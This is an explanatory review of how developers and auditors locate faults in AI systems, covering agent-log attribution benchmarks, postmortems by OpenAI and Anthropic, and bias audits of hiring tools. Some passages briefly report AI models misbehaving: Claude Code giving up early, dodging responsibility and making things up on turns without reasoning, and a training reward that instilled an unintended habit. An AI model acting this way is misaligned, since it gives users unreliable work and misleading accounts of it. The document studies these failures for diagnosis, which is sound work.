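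Binary search needs five questions for a log of 29 steps, which matches the counting bound. But each answer is only the model's opinion, whereas in group testing it comes from running the system. If each answer had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right 33% of the time. When Chen and colleagues later tried the three methods on their own runs, binary search found the right step in 12.9% of cases on average, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole log.

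The original results are now out of date. According to Chen and colleagues, a model reading the whole log in Who&When named the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of runs, but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Reading the log one step at a time gave the best step accuracy.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step, mainly because there are fewer agents than steps. If four agents share 28 steps equally, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 3.6% chance of naming the right step. A model can also mistake a later symptom for the original error and still name the right agent, if the same agent produced both.

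Models have improved since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave both parts of Who&When to newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026). The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
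| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 7B (a small open model) | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0.0% |

Judging from the percentages, the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the decisive step in just one more long log than Opus 5. Models still identify the responsible agent more often than the decisive step, and even the best model misses the step in most long logs.

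### What the log leaves out

The faulty step is hard to find partly because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it was given to read. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date, it may have misread the date or received the wrong one, and its output alone doesn't show which. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from these logs.

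TraceElephant is a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It includes each agent's instructions and inputs, the results from its tools, and the means to rerun the system. An AI investigator that could search the full record identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of runs and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The missing information matters more for finding the step, since knowing each agent's role is often enough to guess which one failed.

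The investigator could also test a suspected step by changing something and rerunning the system from there. This raised step accuracy to 33.3% and barely affected agent accuracy. The gain is modest for a direct test of the counterfactual, although the investigator still had to suspect the right step before it could test it.

Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, one of the systems, an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialised agents. The investigator found 8% of this system's early decisive steps and 52% of the late ones. Most of its decisive errors come early, when the orchestrator plans the task, and a bad plan may look sensible until the steps that depend on it fail. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

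The scores may also be low because grading against a single label counts reasonable answers as mistakes, as the three experts' disagreements suggest. In and colleagues had models diagnose each run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared this ranking with the experts' combined one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. They conclude that the poor results came from earlier benchmarks rather than the models. That seems too strong, because 0.44 is still far from a perfect match and the full traces show that missing information matters too. Combining three different models raised the score on the longer runs to as much as 0.50. Still, a developer can use a ranked list even when nobody agrees on a single faulty step.

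Zheng and colleagues ran seven small open models on the logs, saved the internal activity at the end of each step, and trained probes on it to distinguish the decisive step from the others. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, close to the accuracy of GPT-5.6's direct answers, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues describe the difference between probing and prompting as a gap between what the model knows and what it says. However, the probe had trained on labelled failures and the prompted model had not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning where labelled errors tend to occur.

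They also tried to get the model itself to use the information. Their method, grafting, identifies attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier text to use) that tend to focus on the decisive step. On a new log, it takes a vote among these heads and pushes the parts of the network that write the answer towards the winning step. Qwen 7B then named the right step in 30.2% of short logs and 10.7% of long ones. The push improved the answers, so the heads carried useful information, but grafting requires white-box access.

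### Picking the record before diagnosing it

An error can appear in several places in a log when later agents repeat a wrong claim. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) handles this by splitting the task in two. One small program picks the record (a single entry in the log) where the error began, and another reads only that record and classifies the error.

The first program works as follows:

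1. It removes the agent's name and the step number from each record and turns the remaining text into a list of numbers, φ. Most of these stand for a word, a pair of words or a short string of letters, and are larger if the item is common in this record but rare in others. The strings of letters help to match parts of tool names and error messages.
2. In training, it compares the labelled record i in each failed run with every other record j in that run. It adjusts a list of weights, w, so that the labelled record gets the higher score, w·φ. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(−w·(φᵢ − φⱼ))), which is 0.13 if the labelled record scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Anything the two records have in common cancels out, so the program learns from what distinguishes an error from its echoes.
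3. On a new run, it scores every record and picks the highest. It then reads the agent and the step off the label that it had removed.

The second program also gets context, such as the record's position and the agent's role in the run, and chooses among 14 kinds of error. Neither program is a language model, and together they take about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether choosing a record first would help Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 128 runs from *Who&When Pro* and counted a diagnosis as fully correct only if it had the right agent, step and kind of error.

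| What Sonnet 5.5 received | Right step | Right kind of error | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 67.2% | 27.3% | 19.5% |
| The whole log, plus RecordRoute's agent and step | 87.5% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| Only the record that RecordRoute picked | 87.5% | 44.5% | 41.4% |
| Only the record that a keyword search picked | 41.4% | 21.1% | 10.9% |

The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 25 to 53. Of the 28 extra diagnoses, 17 came from better locations and 11 from reading less text. Sonnet did worse with the text chosen by the keyword search than with the whole log, so reading less helps only if the right text is selected.

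RecordRoute's second program did even better, with 58.6% fully correct. It had been trained on labelled failures from the same agent systems, so it had learned how this benchmark uses its 14 categories, while Sonnet was given no examples.

*Who&When Pro*'s failures are injected, and RecordRoute may be recognising the typical form of an injected record rather than the error itself. Always guessing the last step finds 49.4% of the failures in the text logs, while RecordRoute finds 90.9%. It still finds 86.8% after retraining on logs with the content words and numbers masked, which leaves little more than punctuation, word lengths and words like "the", too little to read what the agents said.

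The results on natural failures are much weaker. On TraceElephant, RecordRoute found the right step in 27.1% of runs, even after training on other runs from that benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B, an older open language model with no such training, found it in 23.9%. When Duan and colleagues held each agent system in *Who&When Pro* out of training in turn, RecordRoute found 49.0% of the faulty steps overall, no better than always guessing the last step. It did better on most systems but much worse on the one that supplied over half the runs.

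RecordRoute may be more useful for making a shortlist. On another benchmark of 126 natural failures, the labelled step was its first choice in 37.5% of runs and among its first three in 77.8%. Three steps chosen at random would include it 34.6% of the time.

### Detecting an error without locating it

In most of these tests, the model is told that the run failed. An auditor who monitors logs also has to decide whether anything is wrong, and experiments on medical text suggest that detecting an error is a separate skill from locating it.

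In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven tools that detect false statements in AI-written medical text. They inserted one error into each of 300 correct statements and recorded its position. Three of the tools give a single verdict on the whole text, so they score zero on localisation however accurate that verdict is. The other four point to a part of the text.

A tool that points to whole sentences is more likely to hit the error by chance than one that points to a few words, so a fair comparison measures how far each tool beats a random choice among its own units. A simple tool that checks each clause against the evidence ranked the error first in 62.0% of cases, 20.3 percentage points above the 41.7% expected from a random clause. A tool that compares whole sentences with other answers from the model ranked the error first in 81.4% of cases, 12.7 points above the 68.7%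 expected from a random sentence.

The most elaborate of the four breaks the text into facts of the form "drug A treats disease B" and checks each one. Developers often promote this design as explainable. The tool came second of five at detecting errors, but it located them in only 39.3% of cases, against 36.0% for a random choice, a difference that could be due to chance. In about 41% of cases, none of the facts it extracted contained the error, so it could not locate the error. The researchers built the tool themselves, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

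Natural errors were harder to mark in the first place. Three language models largely agreed on where the errors were in 40 real false answers, but a human expert who checked 18 of the marked passages accepted only one. Most of the answers reversed the source's whole conclusion, so the error wasn't in any particular phrase. Similarly, if an agent pursued the wrong goal from start to finish, the error may not be in any particular step of its log.

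Models can also fail in the opposite way, by pointing to the right place but misjudging it. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 language models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was correct in only one of the notes. The models classified each note separately as containing an error or not, and cited their evidence. Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that.

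Most of the models flagged too many correct notes. Gemma 3-4B, for example, caught 94.2% of the notes with errors but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. An ordinary score such as F1 can hide this. A model that always answers "error" on a balanced set has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, but it never judges both notes in a pair correctly.

Yet the models often cited the right sentence. On the largest of the four test sets, Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs where a model had flagged both notes. On average, the model cited the erroneous sentence in 70% of these pairs, while a randomly chosen sentence would match about 13% of the time. In 38%, it also cited the corrected sentence in the other note as evidence of an error. The models may only be picking out important sentences. Errors in these notes often concern the main diagnosis or treatment, and a model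 can cite the sentence that states it without detecting an error.

These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The one commercial model tested, GPT-5 mini, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on that test set, and newer ones may do better still. Benchmarks of agent logs could measure false alarms by including runs with no faulty step, as Taylor and colleagues' auditing game did by including benign models.

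### Whether locating the step helps to repair it

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tested whether locating errors better reduces the effort needed to recover from them. They studied assistants that work out what a user wants over several exchanges. The assistant records what it has learned after each exchange, and a single misreading can rule out the right answer for the rest of the conversation. When the user rejects a proposal, their method, Loci, estimates which record is wrong.

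Suppose a traveller wants a non-stop flight under $300, leaving no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant records "non-stop", "under $300" and, by mistake, "before 6 p.m." It proposes the only flight that fits all three records, and the traveller rejects it. Of the four other flights, two conflict only with the recorded time, one only with the price, and one with both. If Loci is set to treat each record as 90% likely to be right, it can score a flight by multiplying together 0.9 for each record the flight fits and 0.1 for each it doesn't. The three flights with one conflict each score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight with two scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

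A record's score is the share of this total weight that belongs to the flights it rules out. The time scores 0.171/0.252, or 68%, the price scores 36%, and "non-stop" scores 0%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several records may be wrong at once. Loci deletes the highest-scoring record if its score is very high, asks the user to confirm it if the score is moderate, and otherwise keeps it.

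Morosini and colleagues measured recovery by the number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses before the assistant got the right answer. In guessing games where Llama 3.1 8B conversed freely and made its own mistakes, Loci needed 8.1 on average, while starting from scratch took 41.8. Checking the records from the latest to the earliest took 20.2, and checking them in Loci's order took 12.0. The last two methods differ only in the order of the checks, so better localisation explains the drop from 20.2 to 12.0.

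Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's mistakes. When Llama ranked the records itself, recovery took much more work than with Loci's ranking, which reduced the average by 41%. One possible reason is that the misreading that caused the failure also distorts the diagnosis, so developers may do better to have something other than the failed model examine the log.

The benefit of localisation depends on how hard it is to recover lost information. In a test on bookings, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city, Loci took 2.6 interactions, compared with 3.2 for starting again. Checking records in a worse order took 3.3 or more, so poor localisation was worse than starting again. Deleting suspicious records without checking them took fewer interactions than Loci's mixed policy, because the assistant could ask for the price or the area again.

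Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, and it assumes the user doesn't change their mind. It also works better when the assistant can delete records one at a time. Because Loci repairs the conversation and not the assistant, the traveller gets the right flight, but the assistant may misread "no earlier than" again in a later conversation.

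## How developers traced faults in deployed systems

In the benchmarks of agent logs, the model is usually told that the run failed. The developer of a deployed product has to work out from complaints whether something is wrong, and many complaints reflect ordinary variation. The cause may lie in the training, the servers or the software around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published three such investigations, into an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT, a set of server bugs in 2025, and a decline in Anthropic's coding agent in 2026.

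Companies choose which investigations to publish and are unlikely to write about a fault that nobody could trace, so these cases can't show how often such searches succeed. The accounts also leave out most dead ends, because companies write them after finding the answer. In the 2026 case, however, a customer published an analysis of the same decline before Anthropic explained it, which allows a partial check on Anthropic's account.

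### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics in its answers. A safety researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked the team to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, increases that didn't seem alarming at the time.

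A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the words became even more common, and OpenAI checked where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

This split alone doesn't prove that the personality was the trigger, because people who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. Anyone with an account could have tested this with only black-box access, by asking ChatGPT the same questions under different personalities. The personality's instructions called for "playful use of language", which explains some of the habit but not why it grew from one model to the next.

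OpenAI needed its training records to find out why its model wrote about goblins. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with the creatures. Because the answers were to the same tasks, a difference in topics can't explain this. The reward may have been responding to a generally playful style rather than to the word itself. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" and scoring the answer again. In either case, the model would have learned to write about goblins.

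A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of response, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the personality to those without it. Reused training data could strengthen this spread, because OpenAI trains models to imitate some of the answers written during reinforcement learning. A search of such data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

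OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about two thirds. The drop therefore supports the idea that the personality was a trigger, but it doesn't test the reward's role. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

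OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can check whether the habit returns. Testing whether the reward and the affected data caused the habit would require training a model without them, and OpenAI gives no figures for such a model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this kind of test on the bug in their AuditBench models by retraining them on corrected data.

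### Three server bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
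- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai characters could appear in an English answer.
- In the same week, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip.

The bugs affected different models at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, and a rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model normally gets 80% right on a 500-question benchmark. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would hit four questions, and getting all four wrong as a result would lower the score by only 0.8 points. In the worst hour, the error would hit 80 questions. If a tenth of those answers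 went from right to wrong, the score would fall by 1.6 points, still within the usual variation.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes a fault even harder to see in a final score. Anthropic later promised to test continuously on the servers that customers used, which suggests it hadn't been doing so.

The average also hid how unevenly the routing error affected people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Splitting the complaints by type of server, as OpenAI split its data by personality, might have revealed the pattern. But when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with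 that day's change.

Anthropic had the weights, the code and the servers, but it had too few examples of failures. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says users' specific examples and descriptions helped it isolate the bugs.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the least likely ones, and picks at random from the rest. Engineers had found in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. The model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4008, for example, are tied after rounding to 16 bits but not in 32. Different parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens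 first, and the most probable one could be lost. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025 the developers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, without knowing that it had been hiding a second bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. If this happened in the medication assistant, the model might give "200" a probability of 90% and still be unable to write it.

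The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug depended on whether debugging tools were on, so replaying a bad conversation was an unreliable test. Anthropic's engineers instead wrote a short program that reproduced the error and sent it to the shortcut's developers. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, so the fault had to lie in how it ran on the specialised chips. A binary search through Anthropic's updates would have led to the August rewrite, but the faulty shortcut was older.

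Anthropic undid the rewrite for three models, with different evidence for each. It had observed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the rewrite there as a precaution. Even if complaints about Sonnet 4 then stopped, that wouldn't show that the compiler had caused them, because Anthropic fixed the other two bugs affecting that model in the same month. Anthropic later replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

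### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations after these bugs, but in March 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting, this time with Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, identified three separate changes to the product behind the complaints. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline.

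| Change | In effect | Why testing didn't prevent it | What located it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | Feedback from users about a change Anthropic had made on purpose |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it | Over a week of investigation |
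| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no loss | Removing lines of the instructions and running broader tests |

The first change was more a misjudgement than a bug, because the tests had detected the loss. Anthropic told users about it in the product, and a spokesperson said it was also in the public list of updates, as Fortune (2026) reported. But most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

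Anthropic made the second change to save money for users who returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it made each edit. It also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity the cache has expired, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning at that point so that there would be less text to reprocess. This was supposed to happen once per idle period, but the bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

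Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the next request couldn't use the cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered only one bug, in changes Anthropic already knew were faulty, so it doesn't show how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms.

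Anthropic located the third fault much as delta debugging shortens a failing input, by removing lines from Claude Code's instructions and measuring the effect of each. One line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. On one of the broader tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both performed 3% worse with this line. When a developer tries many lines on many tests, some drops will occur by chance, but the agreement between two models makes chance a less likely explanation here.

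That 3% is the only measured effect in Anthropic's account. The company reports that it resolved all three issues but gives no before-and-after figures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) cites a Reddit user who said the instructions about length were still there after Anthropic announced their removal. However, the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't appear in the line Anthropic says it removed.

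### What the customer's logs showed

In early April, before Anthropic published this account, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD according to TechRadar, posted a long complaint about Claude Code on GitHub. It drew on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, whose GitHub account also hosts a version of the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote that version from Vanik's logs, but anyone with the logs can check its counts of files read and edited.

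The logs run from 30 January to 1 April. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited. The ratio fell to 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, and to 2.0 in the next two weeks. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then to 33.7%. The rate at which Vanik had to interrupt Claude rose from 0.9 to 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls.

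Another figure, which TechRadar repeated, is weaker evidence. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early or dodging responsibility triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier.

The report attributed the decline to Claude thinking less, and linked it to Anthropic's decision in early March to start hiding the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue* (2026). In the same thread, a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, accused Anthropic of varying the amount of thinking with server load. Cherny's reply and Anthropic's later account confirm only part of the complaint.

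| Claim by Laurenzo, Vanik or noxa | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse | Confirmed, with causes that start on 4 March |
| Claude's thinking was about 67% shorter by late February | Cherny named two changes that would have affected this, but did not confirm the figure |
| Hiding the reasoning was linked to a cut in thinking | Denied. Cherny said the change affected only what users see |
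| The amount of thinking depends on server load | Not confirmed. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models |
| Claude edited more files without reading them | Neither confirmed nor denied |

InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates don't fit well. The ratio of reads to edits was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first of the three changes and before Anthropic hid any reasoning. The deletion bug overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the instruction about length came after the logs end. Noxa also said the decline occurred at maximum reasoning effort, in which case the lower default should have made no difference.

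One of the changes Cherny named fits the dates better. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Noxa said adaptive thinking was switched off too. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny later examined sessions from another user who was already on high effort, and found that Claude had made things up on turns where it did no reasoning. Anthropic's final account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

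The February decline has other possible explanations. Opus 4.6 was new, and some commenters who used it through other products preferred Opus 4.5, so the change of model may account for part of the decline. Requests to the model also rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March as Vanik ran more agents on more projects, but most of that growth came after the ratio had fallen, so it can't explain the first drop. One commenter suggested that the agents, which had added 191,000 lines of code in one weekend, had made the code too tangled for any model to work on.

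The logs aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because they record only what happened. Laurenzo's team could have tested one of them by running the same tasks repeatedly with adaptive thinking on and off. One commenter reported that turning it off and raising the effort restored the old performance. This contradicts noxa's experience, but neither published a controlled comparison. Anthropic could also have run the tasks on the January version of the product. An outsider with good logs could establish that something had changed, and when, but finding the cause required being able to change one part at a time.

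### Monitoring finds symptoms more easily than causes

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources on monitoring AI systems in use. The most frequently reported problem was finding which of several connected components had caused a failure. It came up in 31 sources, but only a few offered direct help with it. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the diagnosis by reading logs.

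The counts depend partly on how the researchers sorted the sources. They list 30 sources that help to make a monitor's output understandable or actionable, but not all of them necessarily support diagnosis. The category includes filters that automatically block a bad answer, and these can work without anyone knowing the cause. The evidence that any of the tools work is also thin. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report testing it in live use.

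Naveed and colleagues divide a running system into five layers: data preparation, the model's processing, the agent's steps, the servers, and the application around them. No source monitors all five, and the servers get the least attention, although all three of Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose there or in the software that runs the model on them. Monitoring all five layers would still not have revealed the cause of the goblins, which was a reward used in training rather than part of the running system.

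The researchers recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every layer. With such identifiers, Anthropic could have checked which servers handled the bad answers that users reported in August 2025. The researchers also want developers to test monitors by introducing faults, including several at once, and checking whether the monitor identifies the component where each began.

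## What outside auditors report and what access they get

OpenAI and Anthropic found their faults by searching their own training data, code and servers. Outside auditors get only the access that a law, a contract or the public version of a product allows, and they have to persuade someone else to fix the faults they find. Their published reports vary widely in how much they help that person.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

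In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use such software only if an auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines it as the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

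Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio and, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires no specific action whatever the auditor finds. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. Local Law 144 would still allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool.

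National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. A low ratio can therefore expose an employer to a lawsuit, but it doesn't show the employer what to fix.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. It may mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have because they took time off to raise children. It may reward phrases more common in men's applications. Or more of the men may hold a licence the job requires. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6 in all three cases, but the first two need different repairs, and the third may not need any. An auditor could test the first explanation with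 counterfactual edits, by filling the gaps in the rejected women's CVs and resubmitting them.

The city's rule doesn't require such tests. It requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's past decisions, and allows test data only if there are too few records. An auditor who works from these records alone has less than black-box access because they can't choose the inputs.

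Most of the records may also come from other employers, because the rule lets an employer rely on pooled data to which it has contributed. Suppose one employer has 900 applicants of each sex and selects half of each, while another has 100 of each and selects 50 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 at the second employer. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so both can publish a ratio of 0.94. If the second employer's cut-off score caused its gap, readers of the audit would have no reason to check that score.

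### What the published reports contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to repeat the results of a single analysis. Some audits that used test data had little to do with how the tool treats people, including one in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

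In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. The true share may be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If n people in a group applied, the tool selected s of them, and x further applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

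s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

In another of the city's examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 51.7% of the most selected group, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The records lack the race or sex of 250 other people. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Across the real audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the other applicants, the share would be 28%.

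One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when the auditor lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed.

They also tried to compare each tool's results from 2023 and 2024. Many reports don't give a version number, so a reader can't use them to test whether a repair worked. A better ratio could mean that the vendor improved the tool or only that different people applied.

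### Who has to comply, and who can repair the tool

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same software differently, and only one would need an audit.

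The city hasn't checked the published audits very thoroughly either. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

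Enforcement may improve. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that in September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. But stricter enforcement of the present rules would mainly produce more ratios.

*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law. The employer has to commission the audit, but usually a vendor built the tool and holds much of the data. The law puts no duty on the vendor, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes stood in the way. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get data, and said the guidance on sampling was so thin that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that made a tool look excellent. After a bad result, the employer depends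 on the vendor to change the tool, which the vendor doesn't have to do.

Interviewees also disagreed about whether auditors should help fix the tools they audit. Some offered advice on reducing bias. Others thought an independent auditor should only assess the tool, since an auditor who recommends a fix may later have to judge it. But an auditor can report which inputs fail, and what they have in common, without designing the fix.

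### A face-analysis audit that led to repairs

The strongest case for black-box audits comes from Gender Shades, which tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of members of parliament through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), using only the access that any customer has. They compared the error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

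The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without naming the firms, and published the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a follow-up test from August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
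| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
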